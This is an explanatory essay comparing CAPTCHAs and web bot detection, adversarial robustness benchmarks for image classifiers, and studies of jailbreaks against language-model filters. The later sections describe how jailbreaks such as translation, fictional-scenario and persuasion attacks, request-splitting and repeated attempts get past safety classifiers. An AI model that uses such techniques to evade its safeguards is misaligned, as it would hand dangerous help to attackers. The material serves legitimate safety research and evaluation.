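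A website cannot fix this by setting harder puzzles, because any puzzle that is harder for paid workers is also harder for visitors. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a puzzle that asked people to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Five weeks later, one of the services that Motoyama and colleagues were studying added it to its price list at $4 per thousand, double the usual rate. Its workers typically took 39 seconds to solve the new puzzle instead of 17. Attackers therefore paid an extra fifth of a cent per attempt, and visitors who were no quicker than the workers lost more than 20 seconds each time.

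Even easy puzzles take up a lot of honest users' time. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) estimates that people had spent 322 million hours on the second version of reCAPTCHA, at an average of 3.53 seconds a session. A thousand sessions take visitors about an hour in total, while an attacker can buy a thousand solutions for a dollar or two.

The charge also works only if attackers pay it for every attempt. The slides for *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* describe a since-closed loophole that gave sellers 25 Google accounts for each CAPTCHA they solved. At $1 per thousand puzzles, the loophole cut the CAPTCHA cost per account from 0.1 cents to 0.004 cents.

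A small cost would hardly deter someone who wants a jailbroken model's help with a weapon and needs only a handful of answers. Small costs are more useful against people who want thousands of phishing emails or scam messages and who, like spammers, depend on volume.

The solving services did much worse when there was no puzzle to pass to a worker. reCAPTCHA v3 scores a visitor's browser and behaviour in the background. The seven services that Ousat and colleagues tested against it succeeded 23% of the time on average, and three never succeeded.

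## What websites adopted when puzzles stopped working

Websites replaced puzzles, which test whether a visitor can do something that software can't, with systems that estimate whether the whole visit looks legitimate. These systems use evidence such as the visitor's browser, device, internet connection and past behaviour. Google began building one for reCAPTCHA in 2013, the year its researchers reported software that could read the hardest distorted text almost perfectly. By 2026 the problem had changed again, because many of the programs visiting websites were AI agents acting for real customers.

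### Scoring the visit

At the end of 2014 Google put a checkbox in front of the puzzle. Its software analyses the visitor's behaviour before, during and after the click, and shows a puzzle only when it can't confidently tell whether the visitor is a person (Shet, *Are you a robot?*, 2014). By 2018 about half of users were getting through with a single click (Liu, *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*, 2018).

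The version that Liu announced scores how suspicious each interaction looks, without a checkbox or a puzzle, and the website decides how to respond. A shop might let a suspicious visitor browse but ask for a phone check before taking an order. The shop can also combine the score with information that Google lacks, such as the customer's past purchases. Liu recommends running the software on several pages, because an attack may show up only as a pattern across them.

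A phone check costs attackers far more than a CAPTCHA does, but a website that demanded one from everybody would lose customers. Scores let a website save phone checks and other expensive obstacles for the riskiest visits. The website still has to choose a cut-off, which involves the same trade-off as the safety margin of an AI model's filter.

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, launched a rival system called Turnstile in September 2022. It runs small tests in the visitor's browser, which Tatoris, Wolters and colleagues describe in *Announcing Turnstile, a user-friendly, privacy-preserving alternative to CAPTCHA*. Some tests check for quirks that distinguish a real browser from a program imitating one. Others make the browser do a short calculation, which takes almost no computing time for a single visitor but adds up for someone making millions of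 visits. Cloudflare adds and removes tests as they become more or less effective.

### What the checkbox cost and what it stopped

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, measured how long people spent on the checkbox version of reCAPTCHA. For 13 months they timed everyone who created an account or recovered a password at the computing school of the University of California, Irvine. The 3,625 participants, nearly all of them students, didn't know about the study, so they had no reason to behave unusually.

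About 80% of sessions needed only a checkbox click, which took 1.85 seconds on average. Sessions with an image puzzle took 10.3 seconds. The average session therefore took about a third as long as it would have if everyone had solved a puzzle. In a follow-up survey with 108 responses, 40% rated the image puzzles annoying, compared with fewer than 10% for the checkbox. The general public probably fares worse, since the participants were students, who are quick, and the researchers used reCAPTCHA's easiest setting. Cloudflare's own figures, reported in Technology Decisions' *Cloudflare releases alternative to CAPTCHAs*, put the average challenge at 32 seconds before Turnstile and one second after.

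Searles and colleagues conclude that the checkbox version provides no real security and that websites should abandon it. They cite a 2016 experiment in which software passed the checkbox more than 50,000 times a day from a single internet address without failing. Google's risk analysis relied mainly on tracking cookies, which are small files that identify a returning browser. Software could create these in bulk. They also cite a 2019 attack that got high scores from reCAPTCHA v3 in 97% of attempts.

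Their verdict is too strong. The attacks they cite all date from 2020 or earlier, and in more recent tests, paid solving services mostly failed against reCAPTCHA v3. Google has probably improved the scoring since 2019, although the later tests also used different methods. A check that attackers can beat may still make low-value abuse unprofitable, as CAPTCHAs did for some spam.

The study also suggests that reCAPTCHA's true purpose is to collect data for Google, and values the resulting cookies at $888 billion. That figure is hard to believe because it comes from multiplying 329 billion sessions by $2.70, the average value of a cookie over its lifetime, as if every session created a new cookie. Tatoris and colleagues, who work for a competitor, complain more narrowly that a visitor whose browser holds a Google cookie gets a better score. They acknowledge that Google denies using the information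 to target advertisements.

Even if Google keeps that promise, risk scoring favours visitors who are easy to track. People who browse in a private window or through a VPN, which hides their internet address, give the software less evidence that they are harmless. They face block pages, demands to register and repeated CAPTCHAs, according to *PACT* (2026), a proposal from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

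### A token exchange, step by step

Device attestation tries to replace this tracking with one fact, which is that the visit comes from genuine hardware. Apple adopted the idea in 2022 under the name Private Access Tokens, using a protocol called Privacy Pass. Tatoris and Guerreiro, in *Private Access Tokens*, describe what happens when somebody with an iPhone visits a website that Cloudflare protects:

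1. Cloudflare, acting for the website, asks the phone's browser for a token.
2. The browser asks Apple to vouch for the phone.
3. Apple checks the phone's components and, if they are valid, asks Cloudflare's token service to issue a token.
4. The service issues one and sends it to the browser.
5. The browser presents the token to the website, and Cloudflare lets the visitor in without a CAPTCHA.

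The user sees none of this. Each company learns only part of what happened:

| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Details of the phone | Which website the user is visiting |
| Cloudflare | Which website the user is visiting | Details of the phone |
| The website | The page requested and the visitor's internet address | Details of the phone |

Cloudflare both issues the token and receives it, so it might seem able to match the two events. A blind signature prevents this. In the version that uses RSA, a standard form of cryptography, the issuer has a public key (N, e) and a secret number d. It signs a number by raising it to the power d and keeping the remainder after division by N. The browser wants a signature on m, a number it derives from the website's challenge and a random value. It hides m by choosing another random number r and sending m·rᵉ instead.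 The issuer signs what it receives:

(m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r (mod N)

The equation holds because raising r to the power e and then to the power d gives r back. The browser divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. When the browser later presents this signature to the website, the issuer can confirm it is genuine but can't tell which request produced it.

The mathematics doesn't prevent every privacy risk. In *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024) assume that companies in separate roles don't pool their records, but the protocol can't enforce this. If only a few people request tokens at the same moment, timing alone may identify a visitor. Davidson and colleagues also allow for the possibility that the attester, Apple in this example, sees the user's internet address, although Tatoris and Guerreiro say that Apple does not.

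### What a token costs an attacker

Cloudflare advertised these tokens as a way for visitors to prove they are human, but Apple checks only the phone, not the person holding it. Software that operates a real iPhone could presumably get tokens too. Davidson and colleagues also warn of "hoarding", in which many devices collect tokens and pass them to a single machine. This is possible because these tokens, like those issued for solving CAPTCHAs, aren't tied to the device that obtained them.

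The protection therefore depends on limiting how many tokens each device gets. If a device costs D, lasts T days and gets k tokens a day, each token costs the attacker D/(kT). At 100 tokens a day, a $100 used phone that lasts a year would produce 36,500 tokens for about $2.70 per thousand, which is within the $1 to $4 that human solvers charge for CAPTCHAs. At ten tokens a day, the cost would rise to about $27 per thousand. These illustrative figures leave out running costs, but they show that a generous limit can make attestation as cheap to beat as a puzzle. Mozilla objects to Apple's tokens but accepts that they have shown rate limits to be effective.

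Privacy makes the ration harder to enforce. A website can't report a misbehaving phone if it doesn't know which phone sent the token. In an example from Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a visitor receives 100 tokens and starts abusing a website after using one or two, and nobody can cancel the rest. Cloudflare is helping to develop credentials that would let a visitor prove a good history with a website without revealing which visitor they are.

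### People without an approved device

A website that accepts only attested devices shuts out everyone who doesn't own one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that issuers also give tokens to people who solve a CAPTCHA, but they acknowledge that a token is then only as hard to obtain as the easier of the two routes. An attacker who faces a strict limit on tokens from phones could pay for CAPTCHA solutions instead, so letting in people without attested devices also makes tokens cheaper for attackers.

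Mozilla's main objection is that a Private Access Token works only if the manufacturer has overall control of the device, so the token also shows the website that the user is following Apple's rules about acceptable software. If many websites required such tokens, people who build their own computers or use an unusual browser could lose access to much of the web.

Cloudflare replies that websites already restrict access and that, without anonymous tokens, more of them will turn to worse alternatives, requiring accounts or identifying visitors by the details of their browsers. It proposes a test for any new method: people anywhere must still be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and get online. If attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal, Cloudflare says, "we should stop". The test is sensible, but the protocol doesn't enforce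 it, and Cloudflare warns that a system built to prove one thing about a visitor can easily come to require proof of others.

### Proving that there is a person

Proof of personhood would let people show that they are real without revealing who they are. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced one such proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify. Websites with good reason to believe a user is a person would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could present to other websites.

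PACT doesn't require approved hardware. According to CyberInsider, users would instead prove that they have something attackers find hard to get in large numbers, which might be a long-standing account with a shop. People still disagree about who may issue tokens, and rud.is' *PACT* (2026) objects that the plan could put a few large companies in charge of trust on the web. The partners gave no date for introducing PACT when they announced it, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*.

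Google instead uses a challenge that visitors pass by scanning a QR code with their phone. Google Cloud says this shows "a unique human is present" and breaks the business model of large-scale attackers. The second claim is more plausible. One person can own several phones, and a criminal hundreds, but buying them costs far more than paying for CAPTCHA answers.

### How attackers adapted

Attackers began acquiring whatever the new systems trusted. They opened false accounts, used other people's devices and rented home internet addresses through residential proxies, services that make a bot's traffic appear to come from an ordinary household. A website that blocks such an address may also block the people who live there. Mobile networks also put many customers behind the same address, so Cloudflare considers addresses alone a weak way to identify attackers.

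Fake accounts present a similar problem, because an attacker whose account is blocked can open another with no bad reputation. The website can trust new accounts less, but this penalises honest newcomers and gives attackers a reason to buy older accounts. Attackers now spend money on looking legitimate instead of on puzzle answers.

### Agents with a customer behind them

Cloudflare's chief executive estimated that bots accounted for about 56% of internet traffic in June 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Much of that traffic is welcome. Search engines have long used bots to index websites, and an AI agent may be buying something for a customer who would otherwise have visited the site themselves, so a shop that blocked every bot would lose sales. Google's successor to reCAPTCHA, Cloud Fraud Defense, therefore tries to judge what Google Cloud calls the "legitimacy and authorization of bots, humans, and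 agents".

Large bot operators have begun to sign their bots' requests cryptographically, using a system called Web Bot Auth. The operator creates each signature with a secret key, and the website verifies it with the matching public key. An impostor can copy the name of OpenAI's agent but can't produce its signature. Cloudflare lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business among the companies that sign requests from their platforms.

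A signature shows which company runs an agent, but not whether the customer using it is honest. Unlike an anonymous bot, a signed agent has an operator the website can hold responsible. If one customer misuses the agent, the website can complain to the operator or block all of its agents, including those working for honest customers.

Many customers won't want every website to know which agent is theirs. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a website limit how many requests each agent makes without learning which agent sent them. That anonymity would also prevent websites from banning particular agents or auditing what they did. PACT doesn't solve this problem either. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (2026), it covers visits that involve a person but not agents acting on their own.

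### Whether the websites won

Websites kept their free accounts, comment sections and online shops after puzzles stopped working. They treat abuse as a running cost, much as shops treat theft. They accept some of it, watch for changes and put the expensive checks where a mistake would do the most harm. This comes close to winning in two of the senses set out earlier, because many attacks are unprofitable and the puzzle is no longer the main protection.

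It is harder to tell how much abuse the new systems prevent. Cloudflare's best-known results, a 91% cut in its use of CAPTCHAs and the drop from 32 seconds to one, measure convenience for visitors and don't show how many attackers got through. No single method has provided lasting resistance either. Every few years, Google and Cloudflare have changed the evidence they rely on, from behaviour around a checkbox to background scores, device tokens and now signed agents.

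Websites can tolerate some mistakes about which visitors to trust because most are small and many are reversible. A shop that trusts the wrong visitor can cancel the order, and a forum can delete the spam and close the account. An AI developer can close an account too, but it can't take back dangerous instructions that its model has already given.

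## Image classifiers and adversarial examples since 2013

Researchers have been trying to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples since 2013, and for much of that time they have measured progress on the same small set of photographs. There is no comparable record for CAPTCHAs, because websites kept changing the tasks. The image research shows how far defenders got on one fixed problem against attackers who followed agreed rules and published their methods.

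### Why tiny changes can fool a network

Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a neural network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. This was puzzling because the same networks did well on photographs they had never seen. The team suggested that these altered images, called adversarial examples, are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to nearly every ordinary image. Rational numbers are similar in that they make up a vanishingly small share of all numbers, but there is one as close as you like to any point on the number line.

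In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained the problem more simply, arguing that networks behave too much like linear functions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a classifier does this with n colour values and weights that all have size m. If an attacker shifts every value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by εmn. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and change the total by only about εm√n. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the deliberate change has about 55 times the effect of the random one. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size.

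Goodfellow and colleagues also used this account to explain why an image that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training data. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Position* (2025) that researchers still struggle to fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist.

### One test and a way to train for it

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. In the standard threat model, the attacker knows everything about the network and may change each value by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that the network still labels correctly after the attack.

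The limit of 8 stands in for the rule that the picture must still show the same thing, because that rule is harder to write down. An attacker who swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog hasn't fooled a network that answers "dog". Real attackers can ignore the limit, so Rando and colleagues treat resistance to small changes as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while it learns and train it on the results. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017:

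min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ from the set S of permitted changes. For CIFAR-10, S contains the changes that move no colour value by more than 8. The network is f, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over all pairs of images and labels. The attacker chooses the δ that maximises the loss, and the defender looks for the θ that minimises the average of this worst-case loss.

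Computing the worst δ is impractical for large networks, so the training software searches for a bad one in small steps. With the usual ten steps per image, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as normal, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Testing has the same limitation. An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is too weak, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

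### Defences that failed

Other researchers looked for defences that were stronger or needed less computation, and many reported excellent results that didn't last. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and bypassed all ten. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others got past thirteen more defences from leading conferences. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate common mistakes, so the result is not a failure rate for all published defences.

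The original tests had misled for different reasons. The detectors caught images that attackers had designed to fool the classifier, but many of the tests didn't include attackers who were also trying to fool the detector. The seven defences that failed in 2018 made the gradient misleading or useless. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in each colour value, and most attack software uses it to choose its next step. The standard attacks therefore failed, but the adversarial examples still existed, and an attack that didn't need the gradient could find them.

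By 2020 most researchers knew they should test a defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that particular defence. The thirteen defences had generally been tested with attacks meant to be adaptive, but those attacks were too weak or left part of the defence untouched. Researchers who propose a defence have to attack their own work, and it is tempting to stop when the attack fails.

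Madry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that survived in 2018. Their 2017 paper had reported a robust accuracy of about 46% on CIFAR-10, much lower than many rivals claimed for their defences. A stronger standard test developed three years later measured the same network's robust accuracy at 44%, only slightly below the original figure.

### The RobustBench record

That stronger test is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. In an earlier large comparison, almost all defences had proved weaker against AutoAttack than their original papers reported. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it to build a public ranking, so that teams would no longer evaluate their own defences. The organisers also accept results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, in case developers build defences that beat AutoAttack without being more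 robust in general.

The table's first row shows Madry and colleagues' network, and the other rows show later networks that led the CIFAR-10 ranking. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered photographs that each network labels correctly.

| Network published | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
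| April 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| Later in 2024 | 75.3% | 93.6% |

Much of the later improvement came from larger networks and far more training images. More training on the same images can reduce robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a network's robust accuracy on test images jumping partway through training and then falling. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so teams began generating synthetic ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their April 2024 network on 500 million samples, about seven-eighths of them synthetic.

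The record was still 75.3% in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 98 robust networks in this part of the ranking and found none published after 2024. This doesn't show that further progress is impossible, because many researchers had moved on to language models by then.

Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. The best ordinary network labels 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while the most robust one manages 93.6%, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of the difference comes from the type of network, since ordinary networks of similar design to the robust one score about 95% to 96%. The loss is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the ten most robust networks average 21 percentage points below the best ordinary one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection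 of photographs, the gap is 13 points. These errors are like a jailbreak filter's false positives, because they affect honest users even when nobody is attacking.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark's limit of 8 is unrealistically generous to the attacker, because even simple software can detect nearly all of the altered images. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection. Ten earlier detectors had also looked effective until 2017, when Carlini and Wagner bypassed them with attacks designed to evade them.

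### How far could the record rise?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where more computing power would lead. They trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other five values come from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays the same. The team also adjusted the formula for the quality of the synthetic images. The adjusted formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality.

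The team estimates that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record network used a little over 10²¹. The projection therefore extends a curve almost a billionfold beyond the data, and a better training method could change that curve. It is good evidence that scaling up 2024 methods would not be enough to solve the problem, but weak evidence of a permanent limit at 90%.

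A small experiment suggests that the limit comes partly from the test. The record-setting network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test photographs. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label those 2,629, and the team judged from their answers that 727 no longer clearly matched their labels. In some, the attack had turned one animal into a recognisable picture of another. Assuming that people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, they would have scored about 90% overall, close to the level at which the formula flattens out.

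No classifier should score 100% on a test in which some images labelled "horse", for example, look like something else to people. When the team removed the 727 such images, the network's score rose to 79.5% and the estimate for people rose to 96.5%. Three researchers judging their own network's mistakes are a small sample, but the network still trails people by 17 points after a correction that favours it.

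### A defence with a proof

An entirely different approach is to prove that no attack within certain limits can succeed. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, dates from 2019 and is the work of Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and asks an ordinary classifier to label them all. The most common label wins. If σ is the strength of the noise, pA the share of copies that get the winning label and pB the share that get the runner-up, the winner cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

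R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution, or bell curve, that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a point. The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. If the alteration has size r, the overlap keeps the winner's share at or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and the runner-up's share at or below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Setting these two bounds equal and solving for r gives R.

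Suppose each colour value runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 90% of the copies get the winning label while 10% get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The worst possible alteration of that size would bring both labels to 50%.

This radius measures the total size of the alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 0.64 allows each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph to change by about 3 steps out of 255 if the alteration is spread evenly. The attacker in the standard test may change every value by 8 steps, for a total size of 1.74. With the same noise, the classifier would have to give the winning label to about 99.97% of the noisy copies to guarantee its answer against a change that large. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen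 and colleagues could guarantee a correct label against alterations up to 0.5 for only 49% of photographs.

The guarantee means that the answer will stay the same, but that answer may be wrong. It also depends on estimating pA and pB from a sample of copies, so it carries a small chance of error, and labelling thousands of copies for each guarantee takes a lot of computation. Most importantly, it covers only small changes to the colour values. Someone who rotates the picture, puts a sticker on the object or takes a new photograph from an odd angle can easily exceed the radius. RobustBench mostly ranks defences by how they perform under attack and refers readers elsewhere for proofs, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

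### What forecasters expected in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned for four AI benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best result on each benchmark in each of the next four summers, competing for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The table compares their central predictions for 30 June 2022 with the results.

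| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which AI did worse than predicted. The forecasters had expected a gain of almost four points, but the record was no higher than in 2021. Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems' abilities were improving quickly and their safety slowly.

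The contrast is real but smaller than the table makes it look. The mathematics result appeared on the day the forecasts came due. The record a day earlier was about 7%, so if the result had come any later, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about mathematics as well. The robustness result, though low, was within the range they had considered plausible, and the record passed 70.4% in 2023. Steinhardt's 2023 review, *AI forecasting two years in*, scored only the mathematics and exam questions. The tournament therefore offers a single scored result on robustness, which points towards slower progress than informed people expected.

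### Does a slow climb count as a plateau?

Defenders against jailbreaks need a level of resistance that holds or rises as attackers and models improve. Adversarial training comes closer to this than any CAPTCHA did. Madry and colleagues' network lost only about two points of accuracy under much better attacks, and later networks raised accuracy under attack by more than 30 points. Defenders who used this method didn't have to start over after each new attack was published.

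But this level of robustness is low for security. The most robust network labels 93.6% of photographs correctly before an attack and 75.3% after it, so the attack succeeds on about one in five of the photographs the network would otherwise label correctly. An attacker who can try ten different photographs has nearly a 90% chance that at least one will work. Each attempt takes little computing time, so the defence adds almost nothing to the attacker's costs. The defence therefore doesn't win in the strictest sense or, for most purposes, in the economic sense.

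The plateau also applies only to attacks that change no colour value by more than 8. Rando and colleagues regard even this restricted problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work. They still think such problems are worth studying, because a fixed rule lets researchers compare methods and notice when a defence has failed. They argue that if the field can't make progress on a carefully defined problem, it has little hope with a vague one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, gives another reason to study them. Even where a network is more accurate than people, an attacker can often reduce it to random guessing, which suggests that networks and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways.

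### Why language is harder

Adversarial training needs a set of permitted changes, a loss that measures failure and a search that finds something close to the worst case. Rando and colleagues argue, in effect, that language models lack all three.

Jailbreaks have no set of permitted changes, because a jailbreaker may type anything. An attack on an image classifier has to preserve what the picture shows, which gives researchers a reason to limit how much the image can change. Such a limit is no use to a developer who wants a model never to explain how to make a nerve agent, since the explanation is just as harmful whatever prompt produced it. Without a limit, a proof also has no equivalent of the radius R to guarantee.

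The loss is a problem because nobody has formally defined a harmful answer. An image classifier's label is right or wrong, but researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can be mistaken or fooled. People without expert knowledge also have trouble telling whether bomb-making instructions would work.

Jailbreaks are harder to find automatically than adversarial images, because software can't change a word in tiny steps and measure the effect, as it can with a colour value. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that human experts still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. Developers therefore trained their models mostly on attacks they already knew about. It was also difficult to keep a record like RobustBench's, because companies change their models without announcing it.

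Rando and colleagues also present arguments against their own view. Jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a classifier has to label every image correctly, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers and can do so by refusing. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless. Refusing also denies help to honest users in fields such as computer security, where they ask for the same help as attackers. Others point out that newer models are measurably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attack, but they see little improvement against the best attacks.

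The comparison with images also leaves out some advantages that AI developers have. The attacker on CIFAR-10 knows every parameter of the network and can make unlimited attempts. The developer of a hosted model can keep its parameters secret, add separate classifiers, limit the number of attempts and ban people who make too many. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers have protected users, but they worry that secrecy and complexity also keep outsiders from testing the defences properly. The thirteen defences that failed in 2020 had all passed their own developers' tests, and other researchers found the weaknesses because they could examine and attack the defences.

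## Tests and proofs of the limits of language-model filters

Published defences for language models have often failed the same way image defences did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to retest 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences.

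### Attacks on a model behind its filters

A jailbreak that works on a model alone may still fail against the safeguards around it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests, sent the resulting prompts to three Claude models, and counted how many of the exchanges the company's current classifier failed to block.

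Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing past the classifier. One automated attack got 92% to 100% of its requests through, depending on the model, and the next most successful attack reached 84% on two of the three models. These percentages are based on only 25 requests, so small differences between them mean little.

Anthropic already knew many of the 28 jailbreaks because people had submitted them to its bounty programme. The low rates therefore show that the company can block most known attacks, but they are weaker evidence that it can block new ones. Even a filter that stops nearly every known jailbreak gives little protection against somebody who has one that works.

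### Why success rates are hard to compare

An attack's success rate depends on who judges the answers and how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using the same 50 harmful requests each time.

They judged the replies in three ways. The simplest counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third uses a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, to judge whether the reply is a refusal and, if it isn't, how specific and convincing it is. The table gives average success rates across the three models.

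| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. The team read one model's 50 final replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal, but they don't help the attacker.

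The language-model judge looks the most sensible of the three, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate it against independent human labels. The same model wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack and then ranked that attack first. *JailbreakEval* (2024), which reviewed nearly 90 papers on jailbreaks, had already found significant discrepancies among 20 automated judges.

The number of tries matters as much as the judge. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request beat the fictional scenario by 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack had up to 25 tries and the fictional scenario had one. When each had up to five tries, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%. It also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

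If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of giving at least one in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama 2, one of their three models. When they sent it the 50 requests once each without any jailbreak, none of the three methods found a harmful answer. When they sent each request 100 times, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%.

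Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of useless replies as harmful, it would record a success for 63% of requests after 100 useless replies to each. Xu and colleagues add that an attack with a high success rate may not work consistently when repeated.

A lower attack success rate in a newer paper is poor evidence that defenders are gaining. The comparison works only if both papers use the same requests, judge and number of attempts. RobustBench standardized this kind of comparison for image classifiers.

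### How much a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak that gets past every filter may still produce a worse answer than the model would normally give. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. In 2025 Kristina Nikolić and colleagues measured it for eight attacks and found losses ranging from almost nothing to more than 90%. A large tax would help defenders, because better filters would force attackers to use more elaborate disguises, which would make the answers worse.

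Zhu and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

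The main reason seems to be that many jailbreaks disguise the request, and weaker models often misread the disguised request before they start on the question, while stronger models read it correctly. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak tax lowered an attacker's scores less than using the older model would have.

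Jailbreaks reduced performance more on harder work. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked through a longer task as an agent, and some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. An attacker who wants a model to carry out a whole project may therefore still end up with a substantially less capable one.

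But Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the automated attack that so often got past Anthropic's classifier, and the tax didn't rise as that attack got better at evading the classifier. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. They tested only one company's models, and most of the jailbreaks in their averages don't get past current classifiers. Neither point weakens their advice, because developers have to worry about the attacks that do get through, and the best of these reduces capability by almost nothing.

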